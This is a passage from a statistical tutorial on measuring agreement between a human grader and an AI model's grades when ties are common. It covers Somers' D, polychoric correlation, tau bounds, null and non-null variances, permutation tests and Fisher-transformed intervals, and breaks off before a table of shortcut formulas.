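In the running example, tau-c is 4 × 775 / 10,000 = 0.31. (Some software and papers may omit the factor of 2, which would give 0.155.) Tau-c divides C − D by the largest value it could take if the graders spread their grades evenly over m levels. An even spread is the wrong standard for outputs that mostly pass. Two graders who agree on every output at a pass rate of 85% have a tau-c of only 4 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.51. Tau-c allows scales of different lengths, so a continuous model score that perfectly separates a human's passes from failures can reach 1, but only when the human passes half of the outputs. For coarse grades with high pass rates, tau-c makes the ceiling problem worse.

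**Somers' D** treats the two graders unequally. If the human's grade is the outcome that the model should predict, D uses only the pairs that the human separates. It is the share of those pairs that the model orders correctly minus the share that it orders the wrong way round, and pairs that the model ties count toward neither share. In the running example, D is 775 / 1,275 = 0.61, which equals tau-b only because both graders separate the same number of pairs. *On the central role of Somers' D* (Newson, 2006) notes that for two pass/fail variables, D is a difference between proportions. Here the model passes 80 of the 85 outputs that the human passed and 5 of the 15 that the human failed, so D is 0.94 − 0.33 = 0.61.

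Adding 1 to D and halving the result gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly drawn human-passed output a higher grade than a randomly drawn human-failed one, with ties counting half. It is 0.80 in the running example. Walz and colleagues show that the same formula extends the AUC to outcomes with more than two grades, where the result is called the *C index*.

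They also prove that D equals 1 exactly when the outcome is a non-decreasing function of the predictor. The model with continuous scores in the human's own order therefore gets a D of 1, where tau-b gave it 0.50. A symmetric coefficient cannot have this property, because a continuous score can determine a pass/fail grade while a pass/fail grade can never determine a continuous score. (Gamma is symmetric and also reaches 1 in this case, but it reaches 1 in others too, such as judge B's, where neither grade determines the other.)

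D suits the common evaluation in which a human marks each output pass or fail and the model gives a fine-grained score. With r = 0.8 and continuous model scores, D is 0.77 when the human passes half of the outputs and 0.82 when the human passes 85%. Tau-b falls from 0.54 to 0.41 over the same change. Like gamma, D is unaffected when the evaluator includes extra outputs that the human failed.

D is appropriate only when the human's grade is the thing to predict, because it leaves out pairs that the human tied and counts the model's ties as failures to discriminate. The evaluator must also report which grade is the outcome, since D depends on that choice. At pass rates of 85% and 95%, D is 0.26 with the human's grade as the outcome and 0.71 with the model's. Tau-b is the geometric mean of the two, 0.43. Using D does not solve the problem with judge B, whose recorded passes and fails give a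 D of 0.33, because its pass mark has already discarded the information that D would need.

If the human uses more than two grades, D depends on the number of grades. Walz and colleagues cut one of two normal variables into more and more equally used grades. For r = 0.8, D fell from 0.77 with two grades towards 0.59, the tau of the uncut variables. Their version based on midranks, *asymmetric grade correlation*, changes much less, from 0.77 to 0.79. They suggest it for researchers who want results that depend little on the number of grades, which is often arbitrary.

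**Polychoric correlation** estimates r itself. It assumes that the grades come from normally distributed impressions, infers each grader's thresholds from how often the grader uses each grade, and then finds the r that best reproduces the table of grades. With two pass/fail graders it is usually called *tetrachoric* correlation. For the running example it is 0.86, which implies an uncut tau of 0.65. Its advantage is that the pass marks don't affect the estimand if the assumption holds, as the last row of the table of coefficients shows.

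Assuming that continuous, normally distributed quantities lie behind the categories can change the coefficient a great deal. Ekström recalculates two of Karl Pearson's examples from 1900. Smallpox data on vaccination give a phi of 0.3 and a tetrachoric correlation of 0.6, and data on diphtheria antitoxin give 0.3 and 0.5. It is hard to say what such a quantity would be for having received a vaccine, or for some AI grades, such as whether a program passes a fixed set of tests.

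The assumption also cannot be tested with pass/fail grades. The table has three free proportions and the model has three parameters (two thresholds and r), so the model fits any table with four non-empty cells perfectly. Other models fit just as well, including Clayton's family of distributions, which Genest and Neslehova used in their simulation. In this family, the association is strongest at one end of the scale. A Clayton model reproduces the running example with an underlying tau of 0.45 if the graders agree most closely about the worst outputs, or 0.83 if they agree most closely about the best. The normal model's 0.65 lies between the two, and the hundred pairs of grades give no reason to prefer it. The assumption can be tested with longer scales. Two five-point scales, for example, give 24 free proportions, while the model has only nine parameters, so a bad fit can be detected.

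### Breaking the ties in every possible way

One can also bound the effect of the hidden order on the coefficient without assuming anything about that order. *Quantifying Uncertainty due to Ties in Rank Correlation Coefficients* (Tsatsanis, 2025) defines *tau-min* and *tau-max* as the lowest and highest values of Kendall's tau over all ways of breaking the ties in both rankings. In one of the thesis's examples, two rankings of five items have a tau-b of 0.71, but tau-min is 0 and tau-max is 1.

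Tsatsanis provides an algorithm that finds the two extreme orders. For the ordinary, unweighted coefficient the two values also follow from the pair counts. To get tau-max, break each grader's ties in the order of the other grader's marks, and put outputs that both graders tie in the same order for both. Every tied pair then becomes concordant. Reversing these choices makes every tied pair discordant. With N as the total number of pairs,

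tau-max = 1 − 2D/N = 1 − 50/4,950 = 0.99

tau-min = 2C/N − 1 = 1,600/4,950 − 1 = −0.68

The width of the range, 1.67, is twice the share of pairs with a tie. Genest and Neslehova work out every value of Kendall's tau that a continuous distribution could have and still produce a given table of discrete values. Their formulas give the same limits, −0.68 to 0.99, for the population in the running example. For two pass/fail variables, they find that the width is at least 1. The lower limit is negative even though the graders agree on 90 outputs out of 100, because the 80 outputs that both pass form 3,160 pairs, and the two graders could rank those 80 in opposite orders and still give the same grades.

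The range can also be wide when the coefficient is high. Among 250,000 simulated pairs of rankings with varying shares of ties, Tsatsanis found 9,100 with a tau-b of at least 0.9, a common threshold in research on search engines. In 7,424 of these, which Tsatsanis calls potential false positives, tau-min was below 0.9, and in 3,238 it was below 0.8. The warning is fair if the ties conceal an order, but it doesn't mean the true value is likely to be near tau-min, which occurs only if the hidden orders conflict wherever they can.

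Tied items may be truly equal, as Kendall noted, with no hidden order between them. In Tsatsanis's example, two pole vaulters clear the same height. A measure that gives credit for matching ties, such as the pairwise accuracy that Deutsch and colleagues propose, suits such cases better.

The range from tau-min to tau-max takes the hundred outputs as given and has no stated coverage, so it is not a confidence interval. It doesn't shrink to zero as the sample grows, because its width approaches twice the probability that a random pair contains a tie. Without ties the range is a single point, even with only ten outputs, when the sampling error of tau is large. Its two ends are also sample estimates. With the other hundred outputs considered earlier, of which both graders pass 84 and fail 6, tau-min would be −0.80 instead of −0.68. An evaluator who believes that the ties hide an order therefore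 has two uncertainties to report, one from the ties and one from sampling, and a confidence interval for tau-b covers only the second.

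## Small-sample bias and the variance when there is no association

The *bias* of a coefficient is how far its average over repeated samples is from the true value, and its *variance* measures how much it varies around that average. For tau-b and rho, the bias is small and the variance matters much more. When the graders are unrelated, the variance has simple formulas that fully account for ties.

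### Tau-a and uncorrected rho

Tau-a gives each pair of outputs a score of +1, −1 or 0 and averages the scores. The expected score of a randomly drawn pair is the population tau-a, so the average over all 4,950 pairs has the same expectation, even though some pairs share an output. Tau-a is therefore unbiased, with or without ties. Statisticians call such averages over pairs, triples or larger groups *U-statistics*. Hoeffding studied them in general in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948), and his examples included Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients.

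Uncorrected rho is slightly biased. Its population value comes from products of a human comparison and a model comparison that share only one output. In a sample, the cross-product P also includes products in which both graders compare the same two outputs. These are ordinary pair scores, and they average to tau-a. P contains n(n − 1)(n − 2) products with three different outputs and n(n − 1) with only two. Dividing by (n³ − n)/12 gives Hoeffding's relation:

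uncorrected rho = [(n − 2) × U + 3 × tau-a] / (n + 1)

Here U is three times the average over triples of different outputs, an unbiased estimate of the population value. (Pohle and colleagues, who scale P slightly differently, give slightly different factors.) Since U and tau-a are both unbiased, the expectation follows by replacing each with its population value, ρ for uncorrected rho and τ for tau-a:

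expected value = [(n − 2)ρ + 3τ] / (n + 1) = ρ − 3(ρ − τ) / (n + 1)

The sample value is therefore biased towards tau-a. In the running example, ρ is 0.2325 and τ is 0.155, so the bias is −0.002 with 100 outputs and −0.011 with 20. For untied normal scores with r = 0.8, the gap between ρ and τ is wider, so the bias is −0.006 with 100 outputs and −0.028 with 20.

### Why the corrected coefficients are biased

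Tau-b and rho divide by quantities that also vary from sample to sample, and the expected value of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the expected values. In the running example, replacing four shared failures with shared passes lowers tau-b from 0.608 to 0.489, while the opposite change raises it only to 0.675. The effects of equal and opposite changes to the sample therefore don't cancel, and the average tau-b falls below the population value. The imbalance grows with the square of the sampling deviations, which is proportional to 1/n, so the bias is also of order 1/n.

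The simulations by Pohle and colleagues measure test sizes and coverage, not bias. For two pass/fail graders with the same pass rate p, a second-order expansion gives

bias of phi ≈ −phi(1 − phi)(1 − 2p)² / (4np(1 − p))

In the running example, this bias is −0.002 with 100 outputs, while the standard error is about 0.11. If both graders pass 95% of outputs and phi is 0.47, the bias is −0.011. On scales with more than two grades, rho's bias also depends on the mix of pairs and triples in its numerator and denominator.

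The coefficients are unbiased when the graders are independent. Every way of matching the human's grades with the model's is then equally likely, and the numerator averages zero over all the matchings while the denominator stays fixed. (This excludes samples in which one grader gives every output the same grade, where the coefficients are undefined.) A test of independence therefore requires only the variance, with no correction for bias.

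### The variance of S without ties

S = C − D is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs. Its *null variance* is its variance when the two sources are independent. Valz and McLeod derive it for untied data in a few lines in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ*.

List the outputs in the human's order. For the j-th output, count how many of the j − 1 earlier ones the model places above it. If the model's order is unrelated to the human's, this count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to j − 1, whatever the other counts are, so it has variance (j² − 1)/12. The counts add up to D, and their variances add up to n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72. Without ties, S is the total number of pairs minus 2D, so its variance is four times as large:

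v(n) = n(n − 1)(2n + 5) / 18

For 100 outputs, v is 112,750 and the standard deviation of S is 336.

### Kendall's correction for ties

When only the human's grades contain ties, breaking the ties at random adds to S a separate score from inside each tied group, giving an untied score. These parts are independent, so Valz and McLeod find the variance of S by subtracting v(t) from the untied variance for every group of t tied outputs. *The Distribution of Kendall Tau-Coefficient of Rank Correlation in Rankings Containing Ties* (Sillitto, 1947) gives a variance for this case and exact probabilities for up to ten outputs.

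If both sources have ties, subtracting v for the human's groups and again for the model's removes too much, because some outputs are tied by both. The full formula, which Kendall published in 1947, adds the overlap back. With t for the sizes of the human's groups and u for the model's, its terms in the running example are:

| Term | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Untied variance | v(n) | 112,750 |
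| Human's ties | −Σ v(t) | −69,825 |
| Model's ties | −Σ v(u) | −69,825 |
| Triples tied by both | [Σ t(t−1)(t−2)] × [Σ u(u−1)(u−2)] / (9n(n−1)(n−2)) | +40,592 |
| Pairs tied by both | [Σ t(t−1)] × [Σ u(u−1)] / (2n(n−1)) | +2,728 |
| Null variance of S | | 16,420 |

The last two terms add up to the average total of v over the groups that both sources tie when the grades are matched at random. They have this form because v(m) equals m(m − 1)(m − 2)/9 + m(m − 1)/2.

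The standard deviation of S is √16,420, or 128, so the test statistic is z = 775/128 = 6.05. The formula for untied data gives a standard deviation of 336, and so z = 775/336 = 2.31.

The first three terms add up to −26,900, so a program that omits the other two would take the square root of a negative number. A reader of the statistics website Real Statistics reported such an error after raising the share of ties in one variable above 75%, though it may have had a different cause. The formula printed in Laurencelle also contains a misprint, n(−1) instead of n(n − 1).

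Laurencelle argues that the simple test for tau-a would be enough for any version of tau, because all versions share the numerator S. Using that test does little harm when ties are rare. In the first of Laurencelle's two small examples, which has one tied pair in each series, z is 2.07 without the correction for ties and 2.14 with it. The difference is much larger in the running example, where ties are common. At its pass rates, phi must exceed 0.52 to be significant at the 5% level without the correction, but only 0.20 with it.

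Dividing tau-b, instead of S or tau-a, by the untied standard error is a different mistake with the opposite effect, because the tie correction enlarges the coefficient but not its standard error. In the running example, the untied standard error is 0.068, while the correct value under independence is 0.101. A nominal 5% test would then give a false positive for unrelated graders about 19% of the time.

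### Pass/fail grades and the hypergeometric distribution

For two pass/fail graders, fixing both pass rates leaves only one free number in the table, such as the number of shared failures d. The score is then

S = nd − (human's failures) × (model's failures)

If the grades are matched at random, d has a *hypergeometric* distribution, the one that describes drawing without replacement. It is as if the model drew its 15 failures blindly from 100 outputs, 15 of which the human failed. With H and M as the numbers of pairs that the human and the model separate, the variance of d is HM/(n²(n − 1)). Multiplying by n² gives

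null variance of S = HM / (n − 1) = 1,275² / 99 = 16,420

Kendall's formula reduces to the same expression. For two grades, Σt(t − 1) equals n(n − 1) − 2H, and Σt(t − 1)(t − 2) equals n(n − 1)(n − 2) − 3H(n − 2). Substituting these and their counterparts for the model cancels every term that does not contain the product HM. The remaining terms sum to HM[(n − 2) + 2]/(n(n − 1)), which equals HM/(n − 1). Brophy (1986) notes that Kendall showed that his general formula covers every combination of untied, tied and two-valued data.

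Tau-b is S/√(HM), so for pass/fail grades its null variance is exactly 1/(n − 1) at any pair of pass rates.

### Rho has the same null variance under any ties

For Spearman's rho, the variance when there is no association is 1/(n − 1) on every scale. To prove this, let xᵢ and yᵢ be the midranks of output i, each measured from the mean rank. Both sets sum to zero, and their sums of squares are A and B. We then match the y values with the x values at random.

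1. Each matched y has mean 0 and variance B/n.
2. Because the y values sum to zero, the y values matched with two different outputs have covariance −B/(n(n − 1)).
3. The variance of the cross-product P adds xᵢ² × B/n for every output and −xᵢxⱼ × B/(n(n − 1)) for every ordered pair of different outputs.
4. The xᵢ² sum to A. The products xᵢxⱼ sum to −A, because the x values also sum to zero. The variance of P is therefore AB/n + AB/(n(n − 1)) = AB/(n − 1).
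5. Random matching leaves A and B unchanged, so rho = P/√(AB) has variance 1/(n − 1).

The proof holds for any pattern of ties, provided each source gives at least two different grades. In the running example, the standard error under independence is 1/√99 = 0.101, and rho gives the same z of 6.05 as the corrected test on S.

This standard error is correct only for tie-corrected rho. With unrelated graders, the textbook shortcut gives a value of about 0.62 because of the ties alone. If an analyst applied this standard error to that value, the average z would be about 6.1, which would look like overwhelming evidence of an association.

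### The variances in large samples

Pohle and colleagues derive the null variances for large samples. For rho the variance is 1/n. For tau-b it is

4/(9n) × (1 − t₃)/(1 − t₂) × (1 − u₃)/(1 − u₂)

where t₂ and t₃ are the human's two-way and three-way tie probabilities and u₂ and u₃ are the model's. Without ties this is the classical 4/(9n). They report that Hoeffding had conjectured a dependence on these probabilities, and they know of no earlier reference for the formulas. Kendall's variance leads to the same limit, however. When n is large, only the terms that grow as n³ matter, and these add up to n³/9 × (1 − t₃ − u₃ + t₃u₃), which factors into n³/9 × (1 − t₃)(1 − u₃).

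Each tie factor lies between 1, for untied grades, and 1.5, for pass/fail grades at any pass rate. The null variance of tau-b therefore lies between 4/(9n) and 1/n:

| Human's grades | Model's grades | Null variance of tau-b × n | Standard error, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Pass/fail | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| Pass/fail | Five grades, equally used | 0.80 | 0.089 |
| Pass/fail | No ties | 0.67 | 0.082 |
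| Five grades, equally used | Five grades, equally used | 0.64 | 0.080 |
| No ties | No ties | 0.44 | 0.067 |

### How often the tests give a false alarm

The *size* of a test is how often it rejects independence when the sources are independent. Pohle and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples from each of three discrete distributions, estimated the tie probabilities from each sample, and tested at the 10% level. The tie rates below follow from the distributions they used.

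| Distribution of both variables | Tie rate | Test | n = 50 | n = 200 | n = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson counts | 0.31 | Tau-b | 11.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| | | Rho | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| Zipf (heavy-tailed) counts | 0.40 | Tau-b | 11.5% | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| | | Rho | 11.5% | 10.5% | 10.4% |
| Skellam (differences of counts) | 0.21 | Tau-b | 11.4% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| | | Rho | 11.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% |

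With 1,000 samples, random error would often move these figures by one or two percentage points, so the tests are close to their nominal size even at n = 50. At that sample size, tau-a did slightly worse, at about 12%, and gamma slightly better, at 10.3–10.4%.

These results cover only moderate ties. With pass/fail grades and high pass rates, the normal approximation can fail even though the variance is exact. Suppose two unrelated graders each fail 5 of 100 outputs. If they both fail the same output once, z is 1.6, and if they do so twice, z is 3.7. A nominal 5% test therefore rejects only when they share at least two failures, which happens 1.9% of the time. If each grader fails 4 outputs, a single shared failure gives a z of 2.2, and the test rejects 15% of the time. Brophy also finds the normal approximation satisfactory in most cases, but not when ties are "numerous or lengthy".

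Part of the difficulty is that, with two pass/fail graders, S changes by n for every additional shared failure. Kendall recommended a continuity correction of one unit, which is too small to have much effect here. The natural correction is half a step, n/2. When each grader fails 4 outputs, this reduces the z for one shared failure from 2.2 to 0.9, and the test no longer rejects the hypothesis of no association.

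### Exact and permutation tests

A *permutation test* avoids the normal approximation. It keeps the human's grades in place, shuffles the model's grades among the outputs and recomputes the coefficient. The p-value is the share of all possible shuffles that give a coefficient at least as far from zero as the observed one. Shuffling does not change how often each source uses each grade, so every shuffle has the same ties within each source as the original data. If the outputs are independent draws and the two sources are unrelated, the test's size cannot exceed its nominal level, however many ties there are.

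The tie corrections do not affect this p-value. Tau-a and tau-b differ only by a denominator that stays fixed during the shuffling, so they give the same p-value, as do uncorrected and corrected rho. Tau-b and rho can still give different p-values when both scales have three or more grades.

With pass/fail grades the calculation is easy, because the shuffles can produce only a few different tables. *Fisher's exact test* uses the hypergeometric distribution to calculate the probability of each. In the running example, ten or more shared failures would occur in about 4 of every 10 million shuffles. The normal approximation gives a p-value nearly 300 times smaller. Both p-values lead to the same conclusion, but the approximation is unreliable for probabilities this small.

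Exact tests can be conservative because only a few p-values are possible. For the two graders with 4 failures each, one shared failure gives a p-value of 0.15 and two give 0.007. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects only when they share at least two failures, which makes its actual false-positive rate 0.7%.

For longer scales, listing every shuffle becomes impossible, since even 20 untied outputs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A few thousand random shuffles are enough for most purposes. The analyst should count the original data as one more shuffle, so the smallest p-value that 9,999 random shuffles can give is 0.0001.

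Standard software often switches to an approximation when ties appear. StatsDirect calculates exact probabilities only when there are no ties and otherwise uses the tie-corrected normal approximation (StatsDirect, *Kendall's Rank Correlation*). R's standard correlation test is exact for Kendall's tau only when there are no ties and fewer than 50 pairs (StatsDirect, *Kendall's Tau Distribution*). *Cumulant Generating Function and Tail Probability Approximations for Kendall's Score* (Valz, McLeod and Thompson, 1994) covers better approximations, Edgeworth and Pearson-curve, for ties in both rankings, but random shuffling is usually simpler.

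### Independence and a zero coefficient

All these tests assume independence, which is a stronger condition than a coefficient of zero. The two conditions are equivalent for two pass/fail graders, but can differ with three or more grades. For example, two graders might always agree on which half of the outputs are middling, while their "good" and "bad" grades for the rest are unrelated. Tau-b and rho are then both zero in the population, even though the grades are dependent. In large samples the variance of rho is 2/n, twice its variance under independence, and a nominal 5% test rejects about 17% of the time.

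Such a rejection is valid evidence against independence, but it should not be taken as evidence that rho differs from zero. *The robusTest package* (2022) makes the same point for Kendall's test on continuous data and offers a corrected version. A failure to reject does not establish independence either. Bergsma and Dassios (2010) point out in *A consistent test of independence based on a sign covariance* that tests based on tau and rho have power only against "monotonic" association, in which higher grades from one source tend to go with higher grades from the other, or else with lower ones.

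Testing for a zero coefficient without assuming independence requires estimating the variance from how often each pair of grades occurs together. In an ecological data set with 100 pairs of small counts, Pohle and colleagues found almost the same p-value for tau-b either way, 0.025 under independence and 0.026 without that assumption. The difference can be larger, as when a commenter on Real Statistics obtained p-values of 0.014 from the tie-corrected null variance and 0.002 from SPSS for the same data. The commenter traced this difference to SPSS's use of another standard error, which Brown and Benedetti published in 1977.

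### Why the null variance cannot give an interval

The standard error 1/√(n − 1) describes samples in which any human grade is equally likely to go with any model grade, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed coefficient is unreliable when the graders are associated. Under association, some combinations of grades are more likely than others, and the coefficient's variance depends on which ones. In *On the Distribution of the Rank Correlation Coefficient-Tau*, Hoffding (1947), the same author as Hoeffding, expressed the distribution of tau for dependent continuous variables in terms of two probabilities: that two items are concordant, and that one of three items is concordant with both of the others. These probabilities cannot be calculated from grade proportions alone. A permutation test has the same limitation, because shuffling the grades simulates only the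 case of no association. The test can be used to reject a value of zero, but not to determine whether 0.4 or 0.7 is compatible with the data.

An interval based on the null variance can be too wide or too narrow. If a model copies the human's grades exactly, tau-b and rho are 1 in every sample where they are defined, so they have no sampling variation, but the null variance would still give a margin of ±0.20 with 100 outputs. If both graders pass 95% of outputs and phi is 0.47, as in the earlier example with normal impressions, the large-sample variance is about 4/n, four times the null variance. The interval would then be about half as wide as it should be, and even with many outputs it would contain the true value only about two thirds of the time.

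## Standard errors and intervals when the grades are associated

An interval around a coefficient of 0.6 requires the *non-null variance*, which is the coefficient's variance when the two graders may be associated. The coefficient and the sample size alone do not determine this variance. Daniels and Kendall (1947), in *The Significance of Rank Correlations Where Parental Correlation Exists*, pointed out that tau does not completely determine its sampling distribution, although that distribution approaches the normal fairly quickly unless tau is close to 1. In the running example, where a human and a model each pass 85 of 100 outputs, tau-b, rho and phi are all 0.608 and the standard error is about 0.113. If both graders passed half of the outputs and the coefficient were the same, the standard error would be 0.079.

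We can estimate the standard error from the grades themselves. We calculate how much each output contributes to the coefficient, measure how much those contributions vary, and account for variation in the tie-corrected denominator.

### What each output contributes

Take one output and compare it with all the others. Its *net concordance* c is the share of outputs with which it forms a concordant pair, minus the share with which it forms a discordant pair. The tie correction requires two more shares: h, the share of outputs to which the human gives a different grade from this one, and m, the same share for the model. With the proportions of the running example, they are:

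| Output | Share of outputs | c | h | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 80% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Only the human passes | 5% | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Only the model passes | 5% | −0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Both fail | 10% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

An output that both graders pass, for example, is concordant only with the 10% that both fail. The average of c over all outputs is 0.155, which is tau-a.

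Hoeffding's theory of U-statistics shows that, in large samples, tau-a behaves like an ordinary average with one term per output:

tau-a ≈ τ + (2/n) × Σ(cᵢ − τ)

where τ is the population value. The factor of 2 is there because every pair score belongs to two outputs. The terms are independent because the outputs are independent draws. The variance of tau-a is therefore 4/n times the variance of c.

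In the example, c differs from its average by −0.055 for shared passes, −0.205 for disagreements and 0.645 for shared failures. The average squared difference is 0.0482, so the standard error of tau-a is √(4 × 0.0482 / 100) = 0.044. Treating the 4,950 pairs as independent would give 0.005, about eight times too small.

Pohle and colleagues calculate net concordance from cumulative shares of the grades, which gives the same values and works for scales of any length.

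### The delta method for tau-b

Tau-b is c̄ / √(h̄ × m̄), where c̄, h̄ and m̄ are the averages of c, h and m. The three averages vary together from sample to sample. A sample with extra shared failures has more concordant pairs, but also more pairs that each grader separates.

The *delta method* handles this by replacing the ratio with a straight-line approximation. If the average of c rises by 1%, tau-b rises by 1%. If h̄ or m̄ rises by 1%, tau-b falls by about half a percent, because each is under a square root. Applying these rates to one output's effect on the three averages gives its contribution to tau-b:

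Iᵢ = 2cᵢ / √(h̄m̄) − tau-b × (hᵢ/h̄ + mᵢ/m̄)

These contributions average zero, and the variance of tau-b is approximately the average of their squares divided by n. In the example, h̄ and m̄ are both 0.255:

- An output that both graders pass contributes 0.20/0.255 − 0.608 × 0.30/0.255 = 0.07.
- An output on which they disagree contributes −0.10/0.255 − 0.608 × 1.00/0.255 = −2.78.
- An output that both fail contributes 1.60/0.255 − 0.608 × 1.70/0.255 = 2.22.

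The average square is 1.268, so the standard error is √(1.268/100) = 0.113. The ten disagreements account for 61% of the variance and the ten shared failures for 39%. The 80 shared passes account for 0.3%, so the coefficient's precision depends almost entirely on the other 20 outputs.

Ignoring the variation in the denominator would give a standard error of 0.172. Accounting for it gives a smaller standard error here because the numerator and denominator tend to rise and fall together.

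Pohle and colleagues write the same variance in terms of variances and covariances. Let V stand for four times the variance of a quantity across outputs, and K for four times a covariance. Squaring the contributions and averaging them gives

n × variance of tau-b = [V(c) − τ × (K(c,h)/h̄ + K(c,m)/m̄) + (τ²/4) × (V(h)/h̄² + V(m)/m̄² + 2K(h,m)/(h̄m̄))] / (h̄m̄)

The formula published by Pohle and colleagues has a minus sign between K(c,h)/h̄ and K(c,m)/m̄, where this one has a plus. The plus is correct because tau-b falls when either h̄ or m̄ rises, so both covariances must enter with the same sign. The derivatives in their proof also give the two terms the same sign. The choice of sign has a large effect in the running example, where the two terms are equal, so a minus cancels them and the standard error becomes 0.203. The error is probably only in the printed formula, since their simulated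 intervals for independent outputs don't show the excess coverage it would cause.

They estimate the variance by replacing every population proportion with the sample proportion, and prove that this estimate converges to the true variance. Their estimator for tau-b computes the averages τ, h̄ and m̄ over pairs of different outputs. With 100 outputs, this lowers the standard error by 1%, from 0.113 to 0.111.

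The estimated standard error also varies between samples. In the alternative sample of 100 outputs with 84 shared passes and 6 shared failures, tau-b is 0.489 and its standard error is 0.139. With 76 shared passes and 14 shared failures, tau-b is 0.675 and its standard error is 0.095. Samples that underestimate the coefficient therefore tend to have wider intervals than samples that overestimate it.

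### The same steps for rho

An output affects Spearman's rho through its own two midranks and by shifting the midranks of other outputs. Its contribution must include both effects.

Let a be the share of outputs that the human grades below this one minus the share the human grades above it, and let b be the same quantity for the model. These are centred midranks on a scale from −1 to 1. The output's contribution to uncorrected rho depends on the sum of three terms:

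- its own product, a × b;
- the average, over the other outputs, of their b multiplied by +1 if the human grades them above this output, −1 if below and 0 if the human ties them;
- the same average with the two graders exchanged.

Call this sum r. Its average over all outputs is uncorrected rho. For the denominators, let s be 1 minus the square of the share of outputs that have the same human grade, and let w be the same quantity for the model. Their averages, s̄ and w̄, are 1 minus the three-way tie probabilities. The delta method then gives

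Iᵢ = 3rᵢ / √(s̄w̄) − 1.5 × rho × (sᵢ/s̄ + wᵢ/w̄)

The formula for rho has a 3 where the formula for tau-b has a 2 because uncorrected rho compares three outputs at a time. As before, the variance of rho is approximately the average of I² divided by n. The published formula for rho has the same misprinted sign as the one for tau-b.

For an output that both graders pass, r is 0.0225 + 0.0775 + 0.0775 = 0.1775, s and w are 0.2775, and s̄ and w̄ are 0.3825. It contributes 0.07, as it did for tau-b. The other outputs also contribute the same amounts as before, because tau-b and rho are equal in every pass/fail sample, so their standard errors are equal too. On scales with more than two grades, they generally differ.

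### Three other routes to the standard error

Goodman and Kruskal developed standard errors of this kind for tables of counts, treating the cells as a random sample from a population table. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* gives such formulas for tau-b, Spearman's rho and the Pearson correlation. They use raw counts and subtract the average at the end, so they look different from the contributions above, but they are algebraically equivalent. All three formulas give a standard error of 0.113 in the running example.

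SAS uses a second standard error, from Brown and Benedetti (1977), to test whether a coefficient is zero. It keeps the observed table but sets the coefficient to zero in the delta-method correction, leaving only the variation in the numerator. The result is the 0.172 calculated above, which gives z = 3.53. The null variance that assumes independence gives a standard error of 0.101 and z = 6.05. Of the three standard errors for this tau-b (0.101, 0.113 and 0.172), only 0.113 is suitable for an interval around 0.608.

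Norman Cliff and colleagues proposed a variance that psychologists often call "Cliff-consistent". It starts from the exact variance of tau-a at any sample size:

[4(n − 2) × V₁ + 2 × V₂] / (n(n − 1))

Here V₁ is the variance of net concordance across outputs, and V₂ is the variance of the individual pair scores. The estimator replaces both with sample variances. In large samples the second term is negligible and the formula reduces to the 4/n rule. In the running example, the standard error of tau-a is 0.045 instead of 0.044, and applying the delta method to the same formula again gives 0.113 for tau-b.

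Long and Cliff (1997), in *Confidence intervals for Kendall's tau*, compared this approach with several alternatives. They transformed two normal variables to produce tau values of 0, 0.19, 0.41 and 0.71, and drew 2,000 samples of 10, 50 and 200 observations at each level. The consistent variance gave the best coverage and power. Because the simulated data came from normal variables, the study does not directly test the method on pass/fail grades. But the method uses the observed data to estimate how much the contributions vary, and its formula does not assume a normal distribution.

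The *jackknife* needs no formula for the contributions. It removes one output at a time and recalculates the coefficient. In the example, tau-b becomes 0.607 without one of the shared passes, 0.584 without one of the shared failures and 0.637 without one of the disagreements. With n such values, the jackknife standard error is

√[((n − 1)/n) × Σ(value without output i − average of these values)²]

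The jackknife gives 0.119, about 5% more than the delta method. The two agree more closely in larger samples, where removing one output makes less difference. The jackknife is convenient for coefficients without a published standard error and for checking code that implements the longer formulas.

### The Fisher transformation

The simplest 95% interval for tau-b is 0.608 ± 1.96 × 0.113, or 0.39 to 0.83. It treats errors in both directions as equally likely, which is doubtful for a coefficient that cannot exceed 1.

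The straight-line approximation has the same weakness. It predicts that tau-b changes by 4 × (2.22 − 0.07)/100 = 0.086 whether four shared failures become shared passes or four shared passes become shared failures. Tau-b actually falls by 0.119 in the first case and rises by 0.067 in the second.

The *Fisher transformation* stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that it has no limits:

z = ½ × ln((1 + coefficient) / (1 − coefficient))

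On this scale, the same two changes are a fall of 0.170 and a rise of 0.115. The larger is about 1.5 times the smaller, compared with 1.8 times before.

The delta method also gives the standard error on the new scale. A small change in the coefficient is magnified by 1/(1 − coefficient²), so the evaluator divides the standard error by 1 − coefficient². For the running example:

1. The transformed coefficient is ½ × ln(1.608/0.392) = 0.705.
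2. Its standard error is 0.113 / (1 − 0.608²) = 0.179.
3. The interval for z is 0.705 ± 1.96 × 0.179, or 0.355 to 1.056.
4. The hyperbolic tangent converts the limits back to the original scale, giving 0.34 to 0.78.

The final interval extends 0.27 below the estimate and 0.18 above it. Pohle and colleagues recommend the transformation because it improves intervals when the true coefficient is near −1 or 1 and changes them little otherwise.

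The difference matters more in small samples. Suppose that, of 20 outputs, both graders pass 16, both fail 3, and only the human passes the other one. Tau-b is 0.84 and its standard error is 0.143. The plain interval runs from 0.56 to 1.12, which goes above tau-b's maximum of 1, while the Fisher interval runs from 0.26 to 0.97.

The transformation changes only the shape of the interval. The standard error must come from elsewhere, and the calculation above used the one from the table of grades. Many published formulas combine the transformation with a standard error that does not take the grades into account.

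### Shortcuts fitted to data without ties

For a Pearson correlation between two normal variables, the variance on the Fisher scale is approximately 1/(n − 3), whatever the correlation, so computing the interval requires only the coefficient and the sample size. Several statisticians looked for equally simple formulas for rank correlations.

Fieller, Hartley and Pearson proposed constants for tau and rho in 1957. Caruso and Cliff published an alternative for rho in 1997. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, reviewed these formulas and added another for rho. The table shows all four applied to the running example.

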